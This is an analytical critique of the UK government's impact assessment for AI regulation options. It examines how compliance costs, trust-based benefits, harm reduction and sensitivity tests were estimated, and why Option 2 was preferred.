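The last cost to business is the profit that AI businesses lose when a regulator prohibits their systems. The department assumed that Option 3 would ban 3.25% of AI businesses outright. With average revenue of £3.4m and a profit margin of 10%, the loss in 2023 is

3.25% × 3,388 firms × £3.4m × 10% ≈ £37m.

The 3.25% figure and the share of high-risk firms come from the same industry ratings. As a check, the department cited a 2022 survey in which 2.8% of AI businesses thought their products might fall into the EU's unacceptable category.

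For Options 1 and 2, the impact assessment counted a tenth of this loss, or £48.4m, equal to the profit of about 11 firms. Neither option would have banned anything new, but the department expected more active regulators to stop some systems under existing law. The £48.4m is an odd cost to count, because it is profit from systems that existing law already prohibited. It makes up an eighth of Option 2's total cost.

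### What Frontier Economics modelled

Frontier Economics looked beyond compliance costs to how regulation would change the revenues of British AI firms between 2023 and 2032, compared with no new rules. It drew on published research, interviews and a workshop with 14 AI businesses, and conversations with one regulator and two AI experts.

In the model, some firms leave the market because their products are banned. The others pay compliance costs and pass half of them on to customers through higher prices. Each extra £1 in prices reduces spending on AI by 50p. A firm closes, or never opens, if the half it cannot pass on exceeds its profit, which the consultancy set at 10% of revenue. Surviving firms cut research and development spending by half of their remaining costs, which reduces their revenue a year later.

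The consultancy assumed that an EU-style law would also reduce venture capital investment for two years, by causing as much uncertainty as the EU's data protection regulation had in 2018. It took the size of the effect from a study of Spanish companies. The same model includes a gain in sales from greater consumer trust, which the department used in its estimate of the benefits.

Frontier Economics found that bans reduced AI revenues more than compliance costs did, whereas compliance is by far the larger cost in the department's assessment. Most of the difference comes from what each counted. Frontier counted all of a banned firm's revenue as lost, but the department counted only the profit, a tenth of that revenue. Frontier's main results also left out businesses that adopt AI, which bear most of the compliance cost in the department's figures.

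The department did not put a value on lost research spending, lower investment or business closures caused by compliance costs. It discussed higher prices but did not add them to the total. Leaving them out is sensible because the compliance figure already includes the money that firms would recover from customers. The department also used a more recent count of AI businesses (3,269 in 2022) than the consultancy's (1,506 in 2020). It did not apply the consultancy's lower certification cost for large firms.

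The treatment of AI-adopting businesses affects the result most. Frontier Economics offered two ways to estimate their costs under binding rules. The first assumes that compliance costs are proportional to spending, so in-house development, which makes up 40% of the AI market, would account for 40% of the compliance cost. The second multiplies the number of firms that develop AI in-house by the number of systems per firm and the compliance cost per system. The department used the second method and halved the cost per system.

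The first method, applied to the department's figure of £48.8m for AI businesses, would put the 2023 cost to AI-adopting businesses at £32.5m, not £512.8m. Option 3's compliance cost for the year would then be about £81m, a seventh of the published figure. This is probably too low, since a cheap in-house system could need as much paperwork as an expensive one. But Frontier Economics warned that the second method may count firms that said in the survey that they had developed AI but had built something the law would not treat as AI. The consultancy presented the two results as the ends of a range. The department published a single figure based on the upper end, and that choice accounts for most of Option 3's published cost.

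### Who pays

The department estimated that small firms, those with fewer than 50 employees, would pay most of the familiarisation and compliance costs under Option 2. Among AI businesses, small firms would pay 70% of these costs, although they earn only 29% of the sector's revenue. Medium firms would pay 12% and large firms 18%. Among businesses that adopt AI, small firms would pay 92%, mainly because they make up about 96% of these businesses.

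The department considered the cost to each firm insignificant. It estimated the direct cost of Option 2 in 2023 at £1,000 for a small AI business, £3,100 for a medium one and £6,300 for a large one. These are averages over all AI businesses, including the fifth that the department expected to do nothing and the roughly half whose systems would carry no compliance cost. A small firm with three high-risk systems would pay about £11,100 a year. Firms with fewer than ten employees had average revenue of roughly £340,000, so £11,100 would be about a third of such a firm's profit at a 10% margin.

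The department considered exempting small and medium-sized firms but decided against it. It argued that a company's size is a weak indicator of how dangerous its products are. Small firms were supplying AI to the health service and the electricity network, and medium-sized firms had developed some foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and adapted to many uses. Exempting small firms would also have removed about 90% of AI businesses from the regime. The department planned instead to help smaller firms with clear guidance and regulatory sandboxes.

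The decision not to exempt small firms is sound for Option 2, because that option creates no new duties and existing law already applies to these firms. An exemption would have mattered far more under Option 3. The department said that each size of firm's share of the costs was the same under every option, so small AI-adopting businesses would pay about £470m of Option 3's £561.6m compliance cost in 2023. It did not estimate the cost of Option 3 with small firms exempt.

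## Which benefits were given a money value

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology listed six benefits of regulating AI but counted only one in its totals: the extra profit that AI businesses would make if regulation led people to trust AI more. It described the other five and rated them low, medium or high.

| Benefit over ten years | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
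| Greater demand for AI products and services | £35.9m | £35.9m | £56.7m |
| Greater regulatory clarity and certainty | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Development of new markets | Low | Low | Low |
| Less harm from AI | Low | Medium | High |
| Better-informed consumers | Low | Low | High |
| Better and more trustworthy AI systems | Low | Low | High |

The benefit that was given a money value equals 18% of the costs of Option 1, 9% of the costs of Option 2 and less than 1% of the costs of Option 3.

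### From trust to profit

The department reasoned that better regulation would make AI more trustworthy, that people would then buy more of it, and that AI businesses would earn more. For Options 1 and 2, the sum for 2023 is

0.05 × 40% × 0.12 × £11,232m × 10% ≈ £2.7m.

| Factor | What it measures | Where it came from | Department's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Rise in trust, in points on a scale from 1 to 5 | Experts' estimates | Red |
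| 40% | Share of perceived risk that AI regulation could change | Two of the five kinds of risk in a study of online shopping | Not rated |
| 0.12 | Effect of perceived risk on the intention to buy | The same study | Red |
| £11,232m | AI businesses' revenue in 2023 | Forecast based on a government survey | Green |
| 10% | Profit margin | Official statistics on UK companies | Green |

The last factor turns sales into profit, which is the measure the Regulatory Policy Committee prefers for effects on sales.

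A second, much smaller effect comes from data. People who trust AI more should share more data with it, which should make AI businesses more productive:

0.05 × 6.75% × 2/21 × 3 × 8% × £11,232m × 10% ≈ £0.1m.

The 6.75% comes from earlier work by Frontier Economics for the Open Data Institute, which linked one extra point of trust to 0.27 extra points of data sharing. Dividing 0.27 by an assumed starting level of 4 gives 6.75%. The 8% is the gain in productivity from better use of data, according to a 2014 study by Nesta, an innovation charity. Nesta looked at 21 aspects of how firms use data, and only two concern data collection, which gives the 2/21. The 3 is the assumed starting score.

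The two effects together are worth about £2.8m in 2023. If that amount grows in line with forecast AI revenues and later years are discounted at 3.5%, the ten-year total is about £35m, close to the published £35.9m.

### How experts estimated the change in trust

Frontier Economics found very little independent evidence of how regulation affects trust in AI, so it relied on conversations with businesses, two AI experts and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body. The Centre expected regulation to raise trust by a relatively small amount, and thought the effect on purchases was hard to determine.

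The consultancy then gave each feature of a regulatory regime a score in points of trust, with a maximum of 0.5 to be cautious. It multiplied each score by the share of the AI market that the feature would affect. These are its figures for a central regulator enforcing EU-style rules, the model for Option 3:

| Feature | Points of trust | Share of market | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on some systems | 0.25 | 100% | 0.25 |
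| Transparency rules for high-risk systems | 0.50 | 8% | 0.04 |
| Transparency rules for other systems that interact with people | 0.50 | 39% | 0.195 |
| Public list of high-risk systems | 0 | 8% | 0 |
| Conformity assessment | 0 | 8% | 0 |
| Voluntary codes of conduct | 0 | 100% | 0 |

The results add up to 0.485. Frontier Economics divided this by six, the number of features, to get an average of 0.08, which the department used for Option 3. Averaging is the wrong way to combine the results because the three features with no effect halve the total, whereas a regime with all six features should raise trust by at least as much as a regime with only the first three. Adding the effects would make Option 3's benefit about six times larger, or roughly £340m. That may be too high, because the effects could overlap, but even £340m would be less than 5% of the option's cost.

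The score for bans is also odd, because the consultancy assumed that bans would raise trust across the whole market even though it expected them to have a limited effect, since most people would not know about them. As a result, bans provide just over half of the total. The department wrote that experts had identified bans as a strong determinant of trust, and gave the absence of bans as one reason for the lower score of Options 1 and 2.

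That lower score, 0.05, is not in the tables the department cited for it. Frontier Economics published only two averages, 0.08 for the central regulator and 0.13 for its sector-led regime. The second is higher because every AI business in that regime would have to meet transparency requirements, which the experts considered the best way to raise trust. The 0.13 excludes the self-assessments that firms would have to carry out. Including them gives 0.17, which the consultancy seems to have used to calculate the effect on sales. Options 1 and 2 contain neither binding transparency rules nor new bans, so it is unclear which of the scored features would produce their 0.05.

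The department gave Options 1 and 2 the same score because both work through existing regulators and impose no new requirements on AI systems. This is plausible, since few members of the public would notice a new duty on regulators. But it means the duty and the central functions add £183.6m to the costs and nothing to the monetised benefits, even though the department expected them to reduce harm.

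### Can points on a scale become a percentage of revenue?

The 0.12 is rounded from 0.117, which Frontier Economics took from *Effects of perceived service quality, website quality, and reputation on purchase intention* (Qalati, Galvan Vela and colleagues, 2021). The study used an online panel in Pakistan and was about online shopping, not AI, so the department called the figure a "weak assumption". Frontier Economics listed the same limitations but kept the figure because it thought the effect of trust was too important to leave out.

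There is also a problem with what the study measured. Qalati and colleagues treated trust and perceived risk as separate, and examined whether perceived risk changes the effect of trust on people's intention to buy. Frontier Economics treated a rise in trust as the same thing as a fall in perceived risk.

The conversion into money is harder to defend. Frontier Economics described 0.117 as an 11.7% increase in purchase intention for each one-point change in perceived risk. A coefficient from a survey like this normally gives a change in points or standard deviations, not a percentage. If it is in points, the calculation for Options 1 and 2 gives

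0.05 × 40% × 0.12 = 0.0024 points of purchase intention.

The department then counted 0.0024 points as 0.24% of revenue. At that rate, AI businesses would double their revenue if the average answer rose by one point, from 3 to 4.

In the data-sharing calculation, the consultancy converted points into a percentage by dividing by the starting level. Doing the same here, with a starting level of 3, would reduce the £2.7m to £0.9m. This would still be arbitrary, because numbering the same five survey answers from 0 to 4 would make the starting level 2 and the benefit £1.3m. A proper conversion needs evidence of how much more people spend when their answers change, and neither the department nor Frontier Economics had any.

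The department also calculated a gain from consumer spending using a revenue figure based entirely on spending by businesses. Frontier Economics started with the £16.7bn that UK businesses spent on AI technology in 2020. It subtracted 40% for systems developed in-house and 22% of the remainder for imports, which left £7.8bn, and projected that this would grow to £11.4bn by 2023. The department's figure of £11,232m is slightly lower. Consumers' trust could still affect what businesses buy, for example if a bank avoids chatbots that its customers dislike, but a study of online shoppers does not measure that effect.

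Extra sales do not always benefit society either. If customers who spend more on AI spend less on something else, some of the profit only moves from one firm to another. The department had itself argued that people buy too much of an AI product when they do not know its drawbacks. More trust is therefore beneficial only if AI has become more trustworthy.

In its sensitivity analysis, the department varied the trust score for Options 1 and 2 from 0.01 to 0.1 and the shopping coefficient from 0.05 to 0.2. The estimated ten-year benefit ranged from £4.2m to £121.6m. This shows how the estimate changes with those inputs but doesn't test whether the method is valid.

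### The £2bn to £4bn for regulatory clarity

Many businesses had told the government that they did not understand how the law applied to AI. The department expected all three options to help, and Options 2 and 3 to help more because they would coordinate regulation across sectors. It also credited Option 2 for its "test-and-learn" approach, which would let the government fix whatever did not work. That is an advantage, but a framework designed to change also gives firms less certainty about future rules.

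To indicate the size of the benefit, the department used two government forecasts of what UK businesses would spend on AI technology and AI-related labour in 2025. The central forecast was £119bn and the optimistic one £139bn. Regulation was one of six key barriers to adopting AI, so the department assumed that better regulation would close 10% to 20% of the £20bn gap between the forecasts, or £2bn to £4bn a year. It gave no evidence for this range, which includes the 17% that would result if all six barriers mattered equally.

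The department rightly left this figure out of its totals, because spending is a cost to the business that pays it. If a firm spends £100,000 on an AI system that saves it £120,000, the benefit to the firm is £20,000. The firm might also have gained from spending the £100,000 on something else, such as ordinary software.

The department's method for valuing trust can be used to convert the £2bn to £4bn roughly into profit. Technology made up about a quarter of the forecast spending, and the rest was labour. About 47% of the technology spending goes to AI businesses in the UK, and 10% of that is profit. This gives roughly £24m to £47m of extra profit a year. The estimate excludes any gain to the firms that adopt AI, which could be larger, and it depends on the same unsupported 10% to 20%. Still, it is many times the £2.8m that the department counted for trust in 2023.

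New rules could also unsettle investors at first. Frontier Economics assumed that a sector-led regime would cause about half as much uncertainty as a central regulator. The department accepted that a new framework might cause some short-term uncertainty but expected a lasting gain in clarity. It left both effects out of its totals.

The department treated new markets in a similar way. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation thought that AI assurance, services that check whether AI systems are trustworthy, could one day be as large as the UK's cyber security industry, which contributes billions of pounds to the economy. The department had no evidence of how the three options would affect this market, so it rated the benefit low for all of them. Counting AI assurance revenue as a benefit would have been a mistake anyway, because much of it would come from the firms whose compliance costs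 the department had already counted.

### The £100m for workplace discrimination

The department gave one example of what reducing harm might be worth, taken from Frontier Economics. It starts from an estimate that workplace discrimination costs the UK economy £127bn. If AI caused 1% of this discrimination, and regulation made a discriminatory outcome 10% less likely, the benefit would be

£127bn × 1% × 10% = £127m,

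which the consultancy and the department gave as roughly £100m. Both percentages are hypothetical, and neither is linked to a particular option.

The £127bn came from a 2018 report by the Centre for Economics and Business Research (Cebr), a consultancy. The department noted that the report was no longer accessible online, so it could not say what period the £100m covered. Public Finance's *Workplace discrimination costs UK £127bn a year, says report* (2018) described the £127bn as output lost each year. If so, the saving of £127m would also be yearly, and would total about £1.1bn over ten years, discounted at 3.5%, which is more than Option 2's entire cost.

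The original estimate is too weak to support that conclusion. According to Cebr (2018), £123bn of the £127bn came from gender discrimination, £2.6bn from discrimination against ethnic minorities and £2bn from discrimination by sexual orientation. *Discrimination costs the UK £127bn a year, claims study* (Webber, 2018) reported that the calculation used pay data from more than 500 workplaces. The calculation implied that the economy would be about 7% larger without such discrimination. The researchers assumed that discrimination reduced workers' output per hour and therefore their pay, according to *Study shows that discriminatory workplace practices is costing Britain £127 billion annually* (Recruiting Times).

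That assumption matters because discrimination can lower pay without lowering output. If an employer pays a woman less than a man for the same work, the employer gains the money she loses. This is unfair and seriously harms her, but the economy produces as much as before. Some discrimination does reduce output, for example when biased recruitment software rejects the best applicant. The £127bn figure does not show how much of the discrimination reduces output, or how much of it AI could cause.

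The department also quoted the Equality and Human Rights Commission's figures for injury to feelings in discrimination claims. They run from £900 to £8,600 for minor, isolated episodes and from £25,700 to £42,900 for more serious ones, on top of any financial loss. At these rates, preventing about 2,300 to 3,900 serious cases would be worth £100m. This would be a better starting point than the £127bn because it values the harm to each victim directly, but it lacks an estimate of how many cases AI causes and how many regulation would prevent.

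### Why harm reduction received only a rating

Reducing harm was the main reason for regulating AI, but the department rated it only as "low", "medium" or "high" when comparing the options. It rated Option 1 low because regulators could ignore the principles, and some of the people it consulted feared that a voluntary approach would be unenforceable. It rated Option 2 medium because the duty made regulators more likely to act and the central functions would help with risks that fell between regulators. It rated Option 3 high because businesses would have to follow enforceable rules.

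This order is reasonable, but the ratings do not show how far apart the options are. The department did not define the ratings, so "medium" could mean twice as much harm prevented as "low", or ten times as much. It also did not rate catastrophic harm separately. The ratings for consumers overlap, because the department described higher-quality AI partly as safer and less biased, and reduced harm already includes improvements in safety and bias.

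The study the department commissioned from Frontier Economics offers little support for the ratings. The firm concluded that it could not tell whether a central regulator or a sector-led regime would better reduce harm to consumers. But both regimes it compared had binding rules, so this does not contradict the department's view that binding rules prevent more harm than voluntary ones.

One of the department's two reasons for not putting a value on harm reduction was that AI risks are numerous and depend on context. This is true, but compliance costs also depend on context, and the department estimated those without evidence for several inputs. It could have made equally rough estimates for a few common harms and labelled them the same way.

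The department's other reason was that many harms are non-financial and have no published money value. Its example was bias, although its own case study gives money values for discrimination. Frontier Economics had also found one study that put the cost of online harassment and hate in Australia at about £2.1bn, and another that put the global cost of fake news at about $78bn. These figures have serious limitations and include much harm unrelated to AI, but they show that a lack of money values was not the main obstacle.

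The main obstacle, as the consultancy explained, was that nobody could estimate how many harmful outcomes each regime would prevent. This is a good reason not to publish a single best estimate, because an invented figure could have justified almost any option, but a weaker reason to leave harm reduction out of the calculations altogether. The department could have shown the value of preventing 1%, 5% or 10% of a particular harm, as it did for discrimination, and stated which options seemed capable of achieving each level.

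For the final-stage assessment, the department was running an experiment on how ranking and recommendation algorithms affect online shoppers' choices. It expected the results to help it measure harm to consumers under each option, but acknowledged that the experiment would cover only one use of AI.

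## Why the government preferred an option with a net monetised cost

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology put a money value on only one benefit, so costs exceeded benefits for every way of regulating AI that it considered.

| Option | Net present social value over ten years (£m) |
|---|---|
| Option 0: do nothing | 0 |
| Option 1: voluntary principles | −167.6 |
| Option 2: duty and central functions (preferred) | −351.1 |
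| Option 3: central AI regulator | −7,510.1 |

On monetised costs and benefits alone, doing nothing ranks first and the preferred option, Option 2, ranks third. Option 2 costs £183.5m more than Option 1 and brings no extra monetised benefit. Of that difference, £86.5m is the cost of extra government staff. The other £97.0m falls on businesses, because the department expected the new duty on regulators to make more of them act.

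The department could properly prefer an option with a net monetised cost if it explained what that cost would achieve. HM Treasury tells officials to consider the monetised total together with risks, uncertainties and effects that have no money value. Its *Green Book Review final report* says the appraisal manual helps officials advise on how to achieve an explicit policy objective and maximise social value.

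### The judgement against the three objectives

The department compared the options by listing the pros and cons of each under its three policy objectives. The main entries for the three regulatory options are below.

| Objective | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth and prosperity | More clarity and small burdens, but regulators may be inconsistent | More clarity and small burdens, with coordination between regulators | More clarity, but large burdens, an inflexible regime and less innovation |
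| Public trust | More attention to AI, but regulators may be unable to apply the principles | Help for less experienced regulators and a focus on the highest risks, but no new powers or explicit consumer rights | A significant fall in risk and new consumer rights, but possible confusion over who regulates what |
| Global leadership | Few trade barriers, but inconsistency may make regulation less effective | Few trade barriers and international support, but work needed on compatibility with the EU | No advantages; exposure to changes in EU rules and trade barriers with other countries |

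From this the department concluded that Option 2 was, on balance, most likely to achieve the objectives. It did not weight the objectives, so the conclusion depends on how much each one matters. Option 2 looks at least as good as Option 1 on all three. It does better than Option 3 on growth and leadership but worse on public trust, which included reducing harm. Someone who cared mainly about reducing harm could use the same table to choose Option 3.

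The leadership objective also favoured a British approach from the start. One of its metrics was to negotiate a Council of Europe position that left the UK free to regulate AI in its own way, "not bound to other international approaches". An option that copied EU rules was unlikely to score well on that metric. The department also expected that, if it did nothing, the UK would adopt another country's framework by default, and it listed this as a drawback. That expectation fits poorly with its own baseline, in which few firms followed the EU rules unless they had to.

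On the cover sheet, the department wrote that Option 2 would improve outcomes relative to Option 1 and impose much lower burdens than Option 3. Both claims are plausible, but they compare Option 2 with the weaker option on outcomes and with the stronger option on cost. Almost any middle option would compare well in this way, because it usually achieves more than the option below it and costs less than the one above. To show that Option 2 was the best choice, the department needed to weigh the improvement in outcomes against the extra cost of moving from each option to the next.

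### What the uncounted benefits would have to be worth

Under the Treasury manual, officials making this comparison should calculate "switching values" for each option, meaning the values at which the preferred choice would change. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations* still has a chapter on them. The department published no switching values for AI regulation, but they can be calculated directly from its totals.

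| For this to be true | Uncounted benefits must be worth at least | Equivalent per year |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 beats doing nothing | £167.6m | £19m |
| Option 2 beats doing nothing | £351.1m | £41m |
| Option 2 beats Option 1 | £183.5m more than under Option 1 | £21m |
| Option 3 beats doing nothing | £7,510.1m | £872m |
| Option 3 beats Option 2 | £7,159.0m more than under Option 2 | £832m |

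The yearly figures use an annuity factor of 8.61, based on ten years at a 3.5% discount rate. The benefits must also cover any uncounted costs, such as the loss of harmless AI systems that a ban unintentionally blocks. The department rated that loss low under Options 1 and 2 and high under Option 3.

Option 2 would not need a large effect to justify its cost of £41m a year, which is roughly 60p for each of the UK's 67 million or so people. Preventing about 950 to 1,600 of the more serious discrimination cases a year would cover that cost, at the Equality and Human Rights Commission's rates for injury to feelings. Better regulatory clarity might cover most of it by itself, since the department's spending forecasts convert to roughly £24m to £47m of extra profit a year, although that estimate rests on unsupported percentages.

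Option 3 has to achieve far more to justify its extra £832m a year over Option 2, which is about £12 a person, or the value of 19,000 to 32,000 serious discrimination cases. The department gave both options the same rating for clarity, so the extra benefit would have to come from less harm, better-informed consumers and better AI systems. That is demanding but not absurd for rules covering hundreds of thousands of businesses.

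The step from Option 1 to Option 2 is harder to judge because it adds both the duty and the central functions. When a feature's benefit has no credible money value, the Treasury manual advises officials to compare two options that differ only in that feature, so that decision makers can see what it costs. Ministers could see that the duty and the central functions together cost £183.5m, but not what each cost. This mattered because the government planned to start without the duty.

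### The sensitivity tests

The department varied some of its assumptions, one group at a time, to see how much the totals changed. The last column shows how much Option 3's uncounted benefits would have to exceed Option 2's in each test.

| Test (£m) | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Gap between Options 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | −167.6 | −351.1 | −7,510.1 | 7,159.0 |
| Fewer firms take action | −108.0 | −260.6 | −4,354.2 | 4,093.6 |
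| More firms take action | −338.8 | −519.2 | −10,537.3 | 10,018.1 |
| Twice as many AI systems per firm | −274.9 | −553.0 | −14,174.1 | 13,621.1 |
| 33% high-risk | −398.8 | −785.9 | −21,861.1 | 21,075.2 |
| Smaller effect on trust and sales | −199.3 | −382.8 | −7,559.1 | 7,176.3 |
| Larger effect on trust and sales | −81.9 | −265.4 | −7,379.0 | 7,113.6 |

Doing nothing still ranks first in every test, and Option 3 ranks last. The trust tests barely change the gap between Options 2 and 3, because even the most generous estimate of the trust benefit is tiny compared with Option 3's costs.

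To vary the number of firms, the department changed the share that would act under each option. Under Option 2, the share ranged from 60% to 100% for AI businesses and from 5% to 20% for AI-adopting businesses. Under Option 3, the ranges were 80% to 100% and 20% to 60%. In the low case for Option 3, a fifth of AI businesses would therefore take no action on binding rules, although the department assumed elsewhere that firms would comply. The low case improves Option 2's total by £90.5m, which is misprinted in the results as £81.6m.

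Option 3's total changes most with the assumed share of high-risk systems. The department's central assumption was 8%, but in a 2022 survey of European startups, 33% of respondents thought the EU's draft Act might class them as high-risk. Using 33% roughly triples compliance costs and takes Option 3's total to −£21.9bn. The survey is a reasonable source for a high case, though firms worried about a new law may overestimate how much of it applies to them. The department did not run a low case, but if 4% of systems were high-risk, the total would be about −£5.2bn.

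### The assumptions left out of the tests

The department said it had focused on the assumptions with the greatest impact and highest uncertainty. But it had no evidence for four of its cost inputs and tested only two of them, the two shares of firms taking action. It did not vary the assumptions that firms under Options 1 and 2 would spend 10% of the EU compliance cost and that an AI-adopting business would face half the cost of an AI business.

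Option 2's total would be about −£250m if firms spent 5% of the EU cost, and about −£1.16bn if they spent 50%. The cost to AI-adopting businesses has more effect on Option 3, because those businesses bear about 91% of its compliance cost in 2023. If each faced a quarter of an AI business's cost instead of half, and their share of spending stayed similar over the decade, Option 3's total would be about −£4.5bn.

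The department also did not test its method for estimating these firms' costs. Frontier Economics had offered an alternative that produces lower costs, based on how much firms spend on AI developed in-house. Applying it to both options, and assuming that the 2023 proportions held for ten years, would cut the gap between Options 2 and 3 from £7.16bn to about £1.6bn. Under this method, which probably understates the cost, Option 3 would need to deliver only £186m a year more in uncounted benefits than Option 2 to close that gap. Whether it could do so is much less clear-cut than the published totals suggest.

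The tests left out harm reduction because it had no monetary value that could be varied. Frontier Economics' model could not provide one because it estimated only costs and the effects on AI firms. The tests could therefore show that Option 3 might cost three times as much as expected, but they could not account for the possibility that it would prevent more harm than expected.

### How the department treated uncertainty

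After varying the number of firms acting, the department argued that uncertainty about costs was a reason not to choose Option 3, since the burden on business might be larger than estimated. But the results were roughly symmetrical, with Option 3 costing £3.16bn less than the central estimate if fewer firms acted and £3.03bn more if more did. This test gives no reason to expect costs above the estimate. The tests on systems per firm and high-risk systems do suggest higher costs, but only because the department ran them in one direction.

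The department accepted that Option 2 might not address every risk from AI, and proposed to monitor those risks and respond as they emerged. Although it had argued against Option 3 because costs might be greater, it did not count the possibility of greater harm in that option's favour. It did warn that the consequences of delay would increase as more people used AI, but it used this to argue for Option 2 over doing nothing, not to choose between Options 2 and 3.

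There is a reasonable case for treating uncertainty about cost differently from uncertainty about harm. A business that has spent money complying with a bad rule cannot get it back, while a government that starts with weak rules can strengthen them. Binding rules would also certainly cost something, whereas their effect on harm is uncertain. But people who are harmed do not get their losses back either, and a better rule in 2027 does nothing for a job applicant whom a biased system rejected in 2024. Carnegie UK (2024), a charitable foundation, urged the government to base its long-term approach on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of certainty about a serious harm is not a reason to delay preventing it. Applied strictly, that principle could justify almost any rule, so it does not settle the choice. To treat both kinds of uncertainty alike, the impact assessment would have had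 to give high and low estimates for harm as well as for cost.

### The argument for starting light

The department's best defence of Option 2 was that it could start with a light regime and adapt. The argument has four premises:

1. Little evidence exists on how to regulate AI, and nobody fully understands where the technology is heading.
2. Rigid rules made too early could become outdated and disrupt innovation.
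3. Monitoring would show where firms departed from the principles and regulators lacked the power to stop them.
4. The government could then propose targeted changes, and Parliament could pass them quickly.

The department acknowledged that there would be some delay between a new risk and a new law, and judged this acceptable.

The argument is strongest for ordinary, gradual harms, such as biased recruitment or misleading chatbots, where early cases can warn of later ones. It is much weaker for irreversible harms. For gradual harms, the value of waiting depends on how much harm stricter rules would prevent. If Option 3, at its extra cost of £832m, prevented £1bn more harm a year than Option 2, each year of delay would lose the country £168m. If it prevented only £500m more, each year of delay would save £332m. The department had no estimate of the harm, so starting with the cheaper option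 was a sensible way to find out, provided the government did so and acted on what it learned.

#### Thin evidence

The department was right that nobody knew which rules worked best, because no country had a framework mature enough to evaluate. There was more evidence that harm was occurring. The department itself cited studies of discrimination in hiring, lending, healthcare and housing. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2024), which researches data and AI, welcomed ministers' acknowledgement that AI was already causing harm in many everyday contexts.

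Starting with light regulation also produces evidence mainly about light regulation. If harm continued under voluntary principles, the government would know that the principles were insufficient, but not whether a ban, an independent check or a transparency rule would work better. The best reply is that the UK could learn from other countries. The EU was about to put binding rules into practice, and British officials could study the results without British firms paying to comply with similar rules. This is an advantage of regulating later, though people in the UK would bear any preventable harm in the meantime.

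#### The cost of rigid rules

The EU's experience supported the department's position. In *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, Roberts, Babuta and colleagues (2023) observed that the EU's draft AI Act was arguably already struggling with large language models, and that policymakers were having to revise it. They considered the UK's approach more flexible. The College of Policing, for example, had issued national guidance on live facial recognition without any new statute. But they added that guidance can protect people only as well as the law it is based on.

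The weak point in this argument is the assumption that statutory rules must be rigid. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued in the New Statesman that a huge range of designs lay between a minimal duty on regulators and the EU's detailed product rules. A law can set a general duty and let ministers or regulators fill in the details, which they can change without a new Act. The department excluded this approach from Option 2, under which the legislation would create no powers to make secondary legislation (the detailed rules that ministers issue under an Act). Its concern about rigidity is therefore an argument against Option 3 but not against a flexible binding regime, which was not among the options.

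The department could reply that broad rule-making powers have drawbacks, because firms would not know what ministers might require next and Parliament usually examines secondary legislation less closely than primary legislation. Those are good reasons to limit such powers, but even a limited power would let the government respond faster than it could with none.

#### Monitoring

Charlesworth, Fotheringham and colleagues, legal academics at the University of Bristol, pointed out in *What are the main shortcomings of the ‘pro-innovation approach to AI regulation’* that the white paper did not map regulators' existing remits and powers. They also criticised its lack of detail on who would run the central functions, and with what resources and accountability. According to Computer Weekly's *‘Significant gaps’ in UK AI regulation, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, the Ada Lovelace Institute found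 that large parts of the economy were unregulated or only partly regulated, so it was unclear who would scrutinise AI there. A monitoring team that relied on regulators' reports would learn least about AI in those areas.

The department had argued that regulators often lack the information to tell whether an AI system breaks the rules, and that people may not know they are using AI. But Option 2 gave regulators no new powers to demand information. A job applicant who does not know that software rejected her application will not complain about it, so her case may never reach the monitoring team.

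The department had already listed shortcomings in the law on individual rights, AI safety standards, transparency, human involvement, accountability and redress, so the government did not need monitoring to discover every gap. One example was social media recommendation systems, which can encourage addictive use and spread polarising content. The department thought the Online Safety Bill, then before Parliament, was unlikely to deal with these problems and that AI regulation was the best way to address them. Yet Option 2 placed no new obligations on the companies that run such systems, so the government would still need another law if existing powers were insufficient.

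Monitoring could still work for common harms. Officials could survey the public, commission audits and compare results across industries, even where people did not know they had been harmed. The department already planned to track the proportion of citizens who had experienced harm from AI. A steady rise in that figure would be useful evidence, and if the harm grew gradually, there would be time to collect it. Carnegie UK recommended that the government rapidly map the gaps in existing law, which would have given the monitors a better starting point.

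#### Fast legislation

The department called the UK's parliamentary system "fast and reliable" by international standards, and a government with a majority can pass a short bill quickly. Under Option 2, however, officials would first have to identify a gap, show that existing powers could not fill it, and produce a new impact assessment. Ministers would also have to find time for a bill, and the department could not say when that would happen even for the duty itself.

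In May 2023, Roberts and colleagues doubted that laws for specific uses of AI would follow soon, citing the time needed to set up the central functions and pass legislation, and the government's reluctance to create new statutory requirements. Later events support their doubts. Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (October 2026) described a government struggling to agree how far AI rules should go and which risks they should address. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) reported that ministers would use the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek common international safeguards before introducing dedicated AI legislation at home.

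None of this proves that Parliament is slow. Ministers may have good reasons to wait for an international agreement, and the department's idea of flexibility included the freedom to wait. But for someone harmed by a gap in the law, it makes little difference whether Parliament or ministers caused the delay. The case for starting with light regulation depended on the government being willing to legislate once it found a gap, and Option 2 set no deadline or level of harm that would oblige it to do so.

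## What the Regulatory Policy Committee and consultees said

The Regulatory Policy Committee and respondents to the public consultation, both outside the department, could have tested its figures before ministers legislated. The Committee does not appear to have published an opinion on the AI assessment. The consultation drew 64 written responses on the assessment, many of them critical.

### What the Committee's rating covered in early 2023

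The Regulatory Policy Committee consists of eight independent experts in economics and regulatory policy, according to its *Membership* page. They judge how well a department has supported its case and leave the merits of the policy to ministers. The Committee told departments that a "not fit for purpose" rating means the evidence or analysis is lacking, and that ministers can still go ahead with the policy.

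The criteria for that rating depended on the stage. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Corporate Report* (2023) sets out the criteria that applied in the year to March 2023.

| Stage | Could make an assessment "not fit for purpose" | Graded separately, from "good" to "very weak" |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Rationale and options; identification of impacts; effects on small and micro businesses | Cost-benefit analysis; wider impacts; monitoring and evaluation |
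| Final | Direct cost to business; effects on small and micro businesses | Rationale and options; cost-benefit analysis; wider impacts; monitoring and evaluation |

A department could pass at the final stage with a very weak cost-benefit analysis if its estimate of the direct cost to business was robust and it had properly considered the effects on small firms.

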